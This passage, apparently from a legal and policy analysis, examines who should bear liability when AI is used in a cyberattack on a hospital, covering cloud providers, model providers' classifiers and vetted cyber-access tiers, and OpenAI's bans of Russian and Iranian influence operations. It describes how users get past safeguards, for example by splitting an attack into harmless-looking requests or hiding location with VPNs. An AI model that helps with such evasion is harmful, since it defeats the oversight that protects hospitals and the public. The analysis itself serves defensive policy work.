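Claimants have found other ways around section 230. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026) describes two jury verdicts that avoided section 230 in cases about how companies' products affected children. The verdicts came within 24 hours of each other, in New Mexico and Los Angeles. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's immediate appeal against a trial court's partial rejection of its section 230 defence.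 A company in that position may have to litigate for years before a higher court considers whether section 230 protected it.

### Finding the cheapest place to stop it

Economists would ask which company could have prevented the theft, and at what price. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the standard account of when to penalise a third party for failing to stop someone else's misconduct. Kraakman set four conditions:

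- The misconduct is serious, and penalties on the wrongdoer cannot practicably deter it.
- The third party has too little reason of its own to intervene.
- It can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else the wrongdoer might go.
- The law can get it to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The hospital theft meets the first condition if the thief is abroad or anonymous. Whether it meets the second depends on the company, since large AI companies already run classifiers to protect their reputations, while a small deployer may care mainly about sales. The third is the hardest to meet, because a thief can switch to another service. Whether the theft meets the fourth depends on the layer.

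The least-cost-avoider principle is a way to compare the layers on that fourth condition. Suppose three kinds of misuse would each cause $10 million of harm a year if nobody intervened. The figures in the table are invented, and the cost of each control includes the value of the lawful use it blocks.

| Misuse | Compute provider | Model provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves attack through one testing product | Closes the testing firm's account: prevents $10m, costs $30m | Refuses more security requests: prevents $6m, costs $4m | Demands proof that the user controls the target: prevents $9m, costs $1m |
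| Criminals request ransomware through any of 1,000 ordinary products | Closes the accounts of the products involved: prevents $8m, costs $40m | Runs one classifier for all of them: prevents $8m, costs $2m | Run 1,000 filters at $20,000 each: prevents $8m, costs $20m |
| Thieves run an open-weight model on rented processors | Checks customers and acts on complaints: prevents $3m, costs $2m | Has no control | No deployer is involved |

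The deployer is the best choice for the first kind of misuse, with a net gain of $8 million. The model provider is the best choice for the second, with a gain of $6 million, because it would pay for one classifier, while a thousand deployers would each pay for their own. Only the compute provider can act against the third, and the gain is $1 million.

A second control may not be worth adding. Once the deployer demands proof of control, only $1 million of harm remains from the first kind of misuse, so the model provider would spend $4 million to prevent less than $1 million of harm. But if the deployer goes bankrupt or ignores its duty, the model provider's refusals become worthwhile again, with a gain of $2 million. They are also worthwhile if the stakes are ten times higher. The deployer's check would then leave $10 million of harm, and if the model provider still caught 60% of it, it would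 prevent $6 million of harm for $4 million.

Negligence law has a similar test. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. The deployer's check costs $1 million and prevents $9 million in expected harm, so a deployer that omitted it would be negligent under Hand's test.

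Curl and Rozenshtein would sometimes leave the cost with the user, which does little for the hospital if nobody can find the thief. For material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images, they raise the possibility of joint and several liability. Each company in the chain could then owe the victim the full amount, so none could rely on another to act. Joint and several liability would be a poor rule for security testing, because it would push a cloud company to close accounts that the deployer could have checked far more cheaply.

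### Three defendants

The compute provider has the strongest defence. Its service has many lawful uses, and if it only rents out processors, it doesn't write the exploit and usually doesn't see it. *Taamneh* makes an aiding-and-abetting claim difficult, and section 230 may block a claim that treats the provider as the publisher of a customer's material. The defence is weaker if the provider keeps serving an account after specific and credible evidence of break-ins, or does custom work for the customer. Even then, the hospital would need to establish a duty of care.

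Recent rulings have been less favorable to companies that make or supply models, but most concern what a chatbot told its own user or wrote about someone. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who killed himself after talking to one of its chatbots. According to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *AI Chatbot Lawsuit Clears Key Legal Hurdle in Landmark Case*, the judge dismissed one claim but let the product liability claims continue, and thought it too early to decide whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025) reports that Google had to face the suit too, after the mother argued that it had helped create the technology. An upstream company that helps build a product therefore takes on more risk than one that only rents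 out capacity.

Courts have reached different results in defamation cases against AI companies. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI the same month in a case over false statements by ChatGPT, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The court relied on the company's warnings to users and its efforts to reduce errors. In July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to proceed against Google over false accusations of sexual assault by its Bard chatbot, as Claims Journal (2026) reports. Warnings like OpenAI's would not help much in the hospital case, because they can stop a reader from believing a false statement, but the thief wants the model to be accurate.

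The case most like the hospital's arose from the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A woman whose husband died in the attack says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If the court finds that OpenAI owed a duty to the gunman's victims, the hospital's lawyers will cite the decision. A newer lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT gave a North Carolina woman a personalised plan to murder her husband (Law360, *ChatGPT Murder Plot*).

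The deployer is the most exposed to liability. It designed the product, dealt with the user and could have demanded proof of permission, so it is the easiest to accuse of carelessness. If its product carries out the attack automatically, it may also have to argue about who committed the break-in. Techdirt reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that under the federal hacking law a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Deciding which person is harder. The deployer and its model provider can agree by contract which of them ultimately bears the cost, but their agreement cannot take away the hospital's right to sue either one.

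The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the buyer's computer or in the cloud. The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without proof of carelessness, and the maker of a defective component may be too. The deployer would normally be the manufacturer and the model provider a component maker, and a victim could claim the full amount from either. A compute provider could argue that it supplies a service and has manufactured nothing. The directive does not cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity.

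The directive would do little for the hospital, because only individuals can claim under it. They can claim only for death, injury, damage to property they do not use solely for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. An injured patient could sue, but would have to show that the testing product was defective even though it did exactly what its maker designed it to do. The patient's best argument would be that the public is entitled to expect a tool that attacks computers to check for permission first. A court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, but the presumption will not settle what safety the public may expect.

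### Refusing the customer or looking away

A hypothetical volunteer looks for flaws in free software that hospitals use. Her account brings a model provider $1,000 of profit a year, and her work is worth $10,000 to the hospitals. From what the provider can see, there is one chance in 1,000 that she is a thief who will cause $2 million of damage. If the provider is liable for all damage, it expects to pay $2,000 for an account that earns $1,000, so it refuses her. It could charge her $2,000 more, but she would have to pay that herself while the hospitals get the benefit of her work. Refusing her avoids $2,000 of expected damage, but society loses work worth $10,000.

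Under full immunity, the provider accepts her. But it would also accept a customer who had a one-in-ten chance of being a thief, because other people would bear the expected damage of $200,000. Sotomayor had the same worry about *Cox*, which in her view lets internet companies sell connections to every known infringer "without lifting a finger". Reputation and contracts still restrain a company with immunity, though Prodigy's lax sign-up process suggests they may not be enough.

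Courts have seen the danger of overblocking in other businesses. In *Castaneda v. Olsher*, an injured tenant said the owner of a mobile-home park should not have rented to gang members. The California Supreme Court refused to impose that duty because landlords would turn away families merely because their teenage children or clothes suggested a gang. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Reverse Spiderman Principle* uses the case to argue more broadly that making a business responsible for its customers also gives it power over them. A business that must police customers hires people to do it, and they may look for more to police. In the piracy case, AEI's *Supreme Court Questions Broadband Provider Liability for User Misconduct* points out that many of the flagged accounts belonged to institutions such as universities, where thousands of students could lose access because of a few.

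Negligence is a reasonable middle course, since a provider that takes sensible precautions does not pay for every theft that gets past them. Ramakrishnan favours it partly because courts can consider the benefits that a risky activity brings to others. But the provider has to guess what a jury will find sensible, and it will guess cautiously if refusing a customer is legally safer than keeping one, as under the pay-per-call rules. A safe harbour reduces the guesswork by listing the precautions in advance, much as Congress protected telephone companies that obeyed a police notice. The drawback is that companies may take only the listed precautions.

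If a safe harbour stops protecting a company once it knows of misuse, the company has a reason not to keep prompts or investigate. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits similarly discourages AI developers from studying and disclosing the risks of their own models, even though the public depends on them to do so. He concludes that tort law cannot replace regulation that applies before harm occurs. A safe harbour could reduce the problem by requiring precautions that suit the company's layer, such as asking users of a testing product for proof of permission. It could also prevent a company's own report of misuse from being used as evidence that the company knew.

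## What can a cloud provider see and stop?

A compute provider's best defence in a lawsuit is that it usually doesn't see what its customers do. This is largely true of their prompts and files, but the provider knows a good deal about who its customers are and how they use its machines. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines how governments could use this knowledge, mainly to oversee companies that build the most powerful models.

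### Accounts, hours and traffic

Heim and colleagues used interviews and privacy policies to work out what information cloud providers collect. The table's last column applies their categories to the firm whose security-testing product a thief uses to attack a hospital.

| Information | Does the provider collect it? | Can the customer disguise it? | What it shows about the testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
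| Account details, such as name, payment card and internet addresses | Yes | Often | Who pays the bill, but not who uses the product |
| Type of hardware and hours of use | Yes | Almost never | How much capacity the firm rents |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, at a cost in performance | How busy the machines are and whether they work together |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers do | Partly, at a cost in performance | Perhaps that the firm is running a model, not training one |
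| Code and data, including prompts and answers | Normally no | Does not arise | Who asked for what, and against which target |

Providers also meter the data that enters and leaves their data centres. Encryption hides the contents of a connection but usually not the address at the other end, so the cloud company could find out that the firm's servers had contacted a model provider and a hospital. But a security-testing firm routinely contacts other organisations' servers, so to the cloud company this would look like the normal work of a software firm that uses a model.

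Cloud companies generally promise in their contracts not to look at customers' data without permission, unless they need to keep the machines running or the law compels them. Some also sell "confidential computing", which protects code and data in a sealed area of the processor even while the program runs. Heim and colleagues consider routine access to customers' code and data unacceptable. Such access would catch a few thieves, but it would also expose other companies' trade secrets and hospitals' records, which are held on the same machines.

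A cloud company that hosts models can see more, because prompts pass through software it runs. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, reports that Google's cloud platform logs prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including some of Anthropic's, whatever the developer's retention policy. The platform also scans images sent to Anthropic's models for suspected child sexual abuse material. Amazon, by contrast, promises no logging for Bedrock. So if the testing firm uses a hosted model, the cloud company's policy, as well as its technology, determines whether it has a record of the thief's request.

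### Four jobs for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers act as securers, record-keepers, verifiers and enforcers.

As a securer, a cloud provider protects data centres and the models inside them from theft. This helps prevent misuse because someone who stole a model's parameters could run it without the developer's filters and account checks. Heim and colleagues think existing security is probably good enough against opportunistic attackers if customers also protect their own systems, but not against hackers with a government's resources.

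A record-keeper stores information about customers and their use of the machines, and gives it to the authorities when the law requires. Providers already collect most of this information for billing. Record-keeping is probably the most useful of the four jobs in the hospital case. If investigators trace the attack to an address in the cloud, the provider can tell them which account was using it. That leads them to the testing firm, whose own records may identify the thief. If the thief rented the machines directly, the provider's records may be the only ones.

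As a verifier, a cloud provider checks what customers say about themselves and their work. It can confirm a company's identity, estimate how much computing it has used, and classify the work, such as training or running a model. In one experiment that Heim and colleagues describe, classifiers trained on data from over 3,000 workloads identified with 95% accuracy which of ten model designs a program used. They doubt the result would carry over to a commercial data centre, because the researchers in such experiments mostly ran the programs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that classified 10,000 workloads would get about 500 wrong, and some of those errors could put an innocent customer under investigation. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, comparing their answers with the measurements, and following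 up unclear cases.

An enforcer restricts customers who break the rules. A cloud company can close an account at once, or reduce the customer's capacity or stop one workload while it investigates. It cannot single out a model that is behaving dangerously without looking at the customer's code or data. In the hospital case, it could suspend the testing firm but not the thief. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a provider may deny access, and a way for customers to appeal.

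All this assumes the provider is independent of its customers, which is often untrue. Google builds models in its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have close financial ties to OpenAI and Anthropic. A provider in that position has a reason to overlook violations by its most valuable customer. Heim and colleagues suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and possibly limits on such partnerships. Without at least the inspections, a government would rely on companies to report their own business partners.

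### Checking the biggest customers

An earlier proposal, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023), sets out the identity checks in detail and borrows from the same banking rules as the FCC's proposed checks on telephone customers. The checks would begin only when a customer's total computing approached a threshold, which Egan and Heim suggest setting initially at roughly the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

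Above the threshold, the provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors, and identity details for anyone who controls the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would check these against government registries, ask what the computing was for, and watch for use that didn't fit the answer. It would report to the government any customers who matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, and a request for far more computing than leading models normally need.

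Few companies would reach the threshold, so this scheme would burden far fewer people than the FCC's. Those companies could also afford the paperwork, since Egan and Heim estimate that training GPT-4 cost about $50 million.

The question about purpose is the weakest part. A provider can collect a customer's statement, but Egan and Heim concede that it may struggle to verify it, although the type of hardware and how the chips are connected offer clues. Customers might also split a project into pieces below the threshold, as some bank customers split deposits to avoid a $10,000 reporting rule. Providers would have to compare records to catch this, and antitrust law may restrict how much competitors can share.

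Cloud providers could easily ignore reporting duties if there were no penalties. American banks largely ignored theirs until 1985, when a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp increase in reports.

Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss smaller models that can help with cyberattacks or biochemical weapons, and they exclude inference, the computing used to run models. The thief in the hospital case would stay far below the scheme's threshold.

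### A training run and an afternoon's break-in

We can calculate how far below the reporting threshold the thief would be. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set that threshold at 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as additions) for a training run. The H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. Suppose it achieves 34% of that, the rate Heim and colleagues assume, and runs for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds.

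Operations per chip: 10¹⁵ × 0.34 × 7.8 million ≈ 2.6 × 10²¹

Chips needed: 10²⁶ ÷ (2.6 × 10²¹) ≈ 38,000

Heim and colleagues give a figure of around 60,000 chips, which at this speed would perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations, comfortably above the threshold. On either figure, the customer needs tens of thousands of expensive chips, with fast connections between them, for three months. The provider can see that from the order and the bill without opening any of the customer's files.

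A model performs roughly two operations per parameter in use for each token (a word or part of a word) it reads or writes. Suppose the model uses 100 billion parameters at a time and the thief's attack takes a million tokens.

Operations for the attack: 2 × 100 billion × 1 million = 2 × 10¹⁷

One H100 working at the same rate could do this in about ten minutes. Chips often work less efficiently when a model is writing text, but even if the job took ten times as long, it would need less than two hours on one rented chip. The training run takes 500 million times as much computation.

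If the testing firm's customers run 1,000 sessions of this size every day, the firm needs about seven chips working around the clock. At that rate, the firm would take nearly 1,400 years to reach 10²⁶ operations. The thief's session is 0.1% of one day's work, and it looks the same as a session in which the hospital tests its own server. Lowering the threshold would not help, because the two sessions differ in whether the user has permission, which doesn't change the number of operations.

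Compute records can still reveal the scale of an operation. If a new customer suddenly rents enough chips to run thousands of copies of a model, the provider has a reason to ask why. But a popular new product would produce the same pattern, so the increase alone doesn't justify closing the account.

Even for training, the signal is getting weaker. Ansari reports that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability on the most demanding benchmarks falls roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below even the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Developers can also get more out of a smaller model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times, which adds nothing to the training total.

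### What is feasible once a model is running

Ansari's taxonomy, published in September 2026, rates twenty controls on inference for readiness, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen, including token counts, account identification, output filters, rate limits and ways to suspend access. Two more could be ready in two or three years, and two need longer research. The last, measuring the energy each request uses, is still speculative.

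Most of the fifteen depend on the model's text or its record of requests, so they are useful mainly to whoever runs the model. A company that only rents out processors can identify the account holder, meter use, limit where the work runs and cut off access. It could do all of this before anyone rented chips for AI.

Technologies that might let a cloud provider see more are less mature. The closest to practical use is attestation, in which a sealed area of the processor certifies which program ran there. Google sells the underlying technology, but none of the four companies offers attestation through its model API. Attestation could show a regulator that the testing firm was running an approved model with its safeguards intact. But even a perfect version would not detect the thief, because it could not show whether the hospital had agreed to the test.

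Ansari's ratings show that the technology is on sale, not that it stops misuse. Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty controls adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against a user with a government's resources and none against a government-backed organisation running a model on its own machines. The ratings are also mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the readiness ratings, agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

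Privacy law is also an obstacle. Ansari argues that monitoring individual requests is closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting, and that how much of it the law allows is unsettled. Bank-style checks are therefore a good model for identifying a cloud customer but a poor one for monitoring what the customer's users type.

### Which cloud customers does the law target?

Most of the recent cloud rules and proposals concern foreign customers, and they have two aims. Rules against misuse are meant to stop people from doing harm with a service, while export controls are meant to keep a technology away from particular countries or organisations, even if a given customer would use it lawfully.

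The American proposal of January 2024 was mainly about misuse. It came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. According to BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), foreign hackers were renting American servers to steal data and spy, then quickly moving to new ones. Some rented through foreign resellers that might not record who their customers were. The proposal would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, to make their foreign resellers do the same, and to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

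The proposal would let the Commerce Secretary restrict accounts for particular foreigners with a pattern of malicious use, or for people in a country where such use is common. The second power could cut off many people who had done nothing wrong. A cloud company could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good enough programme to deter abuse. The exemption is sensible because some commenters on BIS's earlier plans warned that skilled hackers would get past identity checks.

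The proposal's status is uncertain. The government has since revoked the 2023 executive order, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks come mainly from the 2021 order, so the revocation did not by itself end them.

American rules restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but BIS has said since 2009 that a company providing computing power is not the exporter of what its customers produce with it. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains that a Chinese company could therefore generally use remotely the chips it was not allowed to buy. The proposed Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences for remote access by foreigners where the use could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS would still have to write rules specifying which chips, customers and uses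 needed a licence.

The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The trade lawyer Scott Wise expects it to bring closer scrutiny of cloud contracts with foreign users, especially those with possible ties to China. In March the bill was pending in the Senate Banking Committee. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

Two later American measures address the same gap. In June, two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026). "Misuse" here seems to mean mainly foreign adversaries renting chips they cannot buy. In November, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. According to the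 law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule covers certain activities at foreign data centres. Kurland (2026), in *New Export Controls on Remote Access*, describes its target as China's remote access to advanced computing.

China has drafted its own export controls. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the October draft lists 23 AI technologies and would restrict companies from deploying certain models abroad. The draft does not cover access through websites, apps or APIs, and it exempts technology that is already public. China's commerce ministry named preventing misuse as one of its aims, but a thief could still send prompts to a model running in China or download an open-weight one.

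A cloud company can check much of the information relevant to export controls, such as where a customer is based and who owns it, but those details are little help in spotting a break-in. Under the American rules, a Chinese hospital might be unable to rent advanced chips to test its own server, while a thief in Ohio could rent one for an afternoon without a licence. The 2024 proposal might require a foreign thief to show identification, but that would mainly help investigators after a break-in.

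## What can a model provider control through its API?

A model provider receives the text of each request and generates the answer, so it can refuse one request and accept the next. A cloud company that only rents out processors can suspend a whole testing firm, but it usually can't read what the firm's users ask for. The model provider can apply controls before a customer sends anything, while the model is working, or afterwards. In the hospital case, all of these controls are limited because the text shows what the user wants done but not whether the hospital agreed to it.

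### Policies, refusals and classifiers

A usage policy lists what a provider's customers agree not to do. It gives the provider a contractual ground for refusing requests and closing accounts, but it doesn't block anything by itself. OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy prohibits using its services to help compromise an information system. The ban includes "dual-use" work, which could serve attack or defence, if the customer has malicious intent or lacks permission. The thief could therefore break the policy by sending the same request that the hospital's tester is allowed to send.

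Anthropic bans mass destruction of data, extortion and denial-of-service attacks (which flood a server until it stops responding) even for security professionals it has vetted. A provider can enforce these bans more easily from the text it processes, because it doesn't need to know whether the system's owner consented. Anthropic also bans any request with stated malicious intent, but users can evade that ban by not stating their intent.

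Developers train refusals into the model itself, using examples of requests it should decline, and it then declines similar ones. It can judge a request only from the conversation, which consists of the user's words, the deployer's standing instructions and whatever the product's tools have found so far. If the testing firm tells the model in its instructions that every user has proved control of the target, the model can't check. A trained refusal works wherever the model runs, including on another company's cloud, but the provider can't easily remove it for one trusted customer. OpenAI partly gets round this by offering separate models with fewer restrictions, such as GPT-6 Cyber, to organisations that pass extra checks.

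A classifier is a separate program that reads the request, the answer or both, and estimates how likely the text is to belong to a restricted category, such as exploit development. Checking answers as well as requests matters because a harmless-sounding request can still produce a working exploit. The provider chooses how high the estimate must be before the system intervenes, and can set looser limits for customers it trusts. It can also adjust the classifier without retraining the model.

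Instead of blocking a request, a provider can slow it down or send it to a different model, and OpenAI tells customers that its system may do either. CSO reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 redirected certain requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Redirecting inconveniences an honest user less than refusing, since the weaker model may still do the job, but it also gives a thief some help.

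Anthropic's default restrictions roughly separate fixing software from attacking it. Its generally available models can review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in a customer's own source code, but Anthropic warns that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or attempts to confirm that an exploit works. They may also block penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to find weaknesses. Having the source code is some evidence that a user has a right to test it, though weak evidence if the code is public. Someone who attacks a live server over the internet offers no such evidence, so the classifiers are likely to interrupt both the hospital's tester and the thief.

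### Reading the requests together

A thief could split the break-in into separate requests. The thief might ask which software the server runs, request a script that tries passwords, and ask how to copy a large database. A classifier that checks each exchange separately could let them all through. A provider that stores the exchanges can review them together and compare accounts that share a payment card, a network address or a target.

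This kind of monitoring requires stored prompts, answers and account details, and it often works only after the model has answered some of the requests. Anthropic requires data retention, with some exceptions, for everyone it approves for advanced security work, so it can watch for misuse.

If the hospital reported a break-in and gave the provider the time and the address of the affected server, the provider could search for matching requests and find the testing firm's account. Before the break-in, though, the provider could not use the same search to distinguish the thief from an authorised tester.

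### Anthropic's three tiers

The text of a request doesn't settle whether it is legitimate, so providers also ask who is making it. Anthropic's main scheme for this is the Cyber Verification Program, which loosens its cybersecurity safeguards for customers it has vetted. The programme used to have one level of access, but its description, which Anthropic updated on 6 October 2026, now sets out three levels.

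| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
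| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

An individual applicant needs a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

For Red Team Access, Anthropic wants evidence that the applicant attacks systems professionally. An established testing firm can show a professional accreditation, or recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such proof must have at least a year's registration, public information about its services and two testers with recognised certificates. It must also supply a recent contract, test report or client reference with the confidential parts removed.

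These requirements would probably keep out a thief who applied directly, but not one who had stolen an approved account. They do less to establish that a particular test is authorized. When an in-house team applies, it must confirm that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. Anthropic accepts this promise before it knows what the targets will be.

Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government. Applicants must show that they have authority to test these systems and explain what they can't do with Red Team Access. Operating critical infrastructure isn't enough to qualify, so a hospital's security team would normally apply for a lower tier.

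A genuine security company can still fail to qualify because of where it operates or whom it serves. Anthropic considers whether someone could compel the company to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about companies that work mainly for military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capabilities on or repurpose them.

Anthropic warns that its safeguards may still block approved customers from doing permitted security work, whatever their tier. Approval covers only cybersecurity, so biologists need separate approval through the Life Sciences Verification Program, which Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists alongside the cybersecurity program.

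### OpenAI's Blue and Red

In February, OpenAI announced its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme, which it has since renamed Daybreak. The Blue tier, which is open to individuals, covers defensive work such as malware analysis. The Red tier covers advanced security assessments and is normally only for organisations.

Every Anthropic tier includes the company's powerful Mythos models, and the tier determines what work the safeguards allow. At OpenAI, the tier also determines which models have relaxed safeguards. Blue customers get fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but only Red customers get relaxed safeguards on the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber, and their API requests to it must come from approved network addresses.

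OpenAI keeps its normal safeguards on by default even for approved customers, who have to turn on the looser ones when they need them. A security team's routine requests therefore stay under the normal checks. Individuals must protect their accounts with a hardware security key, a small physical device for signing in. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after it corrected a technical fault in its identity verification process, and asked the people affected to apply again.

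Axios reported that in April Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations because it considered the model too dangerous to release widely, while OpenAI was trying to make its tools more widely available to defenders. By October, individual researchers on paid plans could apply to use a newer Mythos model for defensive work. Anthropic has therefore moved towards OpenAI's approach, which gives more people access but requires them to prove more about themselves to get the riskiest capabilities.

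### What got two influence operations banned

A provider can suspend an account that gets past its other controls. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two influence operations whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. One group of accounts originated in Russia and the other in Iran.

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian operators mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. They ran a fake research centre whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they worked for, and used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents. But NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they mostly used it to write progress reports for their superiors. In one of these progress reports, they claimed to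 have impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one of the events took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament reacted to the news.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitch them to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under those names in about a dozen outlets. The earliest appeared in July 2025, over a year before OpenAI announced the bans.

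Many of these requests would look ordinary on their own, since people often ask ChatGPT to improve an article about a war or draft a report for a manager. Someone had to notice that a group of related accounts was writing as seven different journalists, and then find the published articles, to see the Iranian deception. The Russians made detection easier by describing their own tricks. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that using AI as a shortcut had helped get them caught.

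OpenAI could not rely on even the Russian reports until it compared them with outside events. Press stories matched the claim about Peru, but the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A provider that relied only on its own records would have overestimated what the operation achieved.

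The bans had limited effect. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators had used VPNs to hide their location. The company could not identify who was behind the Iranian accounts. Closing those accounts did not remove the articles, and NPR found one fake author's posts still online. Much of the research centre's published work came from its unwitting staff, who didn't need ChatGPT to produce it.

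OpenAI shared information on both operations with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny. This matters because police and intelligence agencies can look for the people behind an account, while a provider can usually only close it. Providers also get information from other companies. OpenAI's investigation of a Cambodia-based group began with a lead from WhatsApp, according to its *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). Each company is likely to see only part of an operation, since operators may use different AI models at different stages of their work, as OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts apparently intended for other models.

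In those cases OpenAI could ban the operators because they held the ChatGPT accounts. In the hospital case the account belongs to the testing firm, so suspending it would also cut off honest testers. To cut off only the thief, the provider would have to send the firm details of the suspicious requests and ask it to find the user, unless the firm already labels each request with a code for the person who made it.

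### Someone else's customer

Both providers deal with this problem by limiting what their vetted customers can sell. OpenAI bars them from using Daybreak in products for outside customers and refers those who want to do so to a separate partner programme.

By default, approval under Anthropic's programme covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A company that wants to serve customers needs separate approval for each product or service. The easiest kind to approve is a managed service, in which the company's staff use Claude and the customer receives only a finished result, such as a report. When the three tiers were new, Anthropic was not reviewing products that customers operate themselves, but it now accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Products that let customers prompt the model are still ineligible.

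A product that attacks whatever server address the user enters seems to fall outside these rules, because the product route covers only defensive work. The testing firm could keep its product and accept the ordinary safeguards, or it could apply to sell the same test as a managed service. With a managed service, a thief would have to persuade the firm's staff to attack the hospital, and the staff could ask for written permission first. Anthropic's rule would reduce the risk mainly by putting the deployer's staff between the user and the model.

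The provider can also check the user directly. On some coding tools and other platforms that run on Claude, users can apply to Anthropic and link their approval to their platform account. The hospital's tester could do this if the hospital applied and the testing product supported it. Anthropic would then know who the user was, but not whether a particular test had the owner's permission.

### Records the provider doesn't have

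Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, so the provider does not keep their prompts and answers. Classifiers can still check a request as it passes through, but nobody at the provider can search for the hospital's address later or piece together a thief's small steps. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber in April, it warned that it might limit access for zero-retention customers and people using third-party platforms. Botcrawl reports that the company was worried about having a less direct view, on those platforms, of who was making a request, in what environment or why.

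Both companies allow zero retention in some cases. Anthropic allows it for internal use by organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let eligible customers store the records in cloud infrastructure they control. This could satisfy a hospital that doesn't want records of its security weaknesses on Anthropic's computers, but how well it helps detect misuse will depend on how quickly Anthropic can examine those records. OpenAI requires organisations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API with zero retention to set up what it calls Private Safety Processing.

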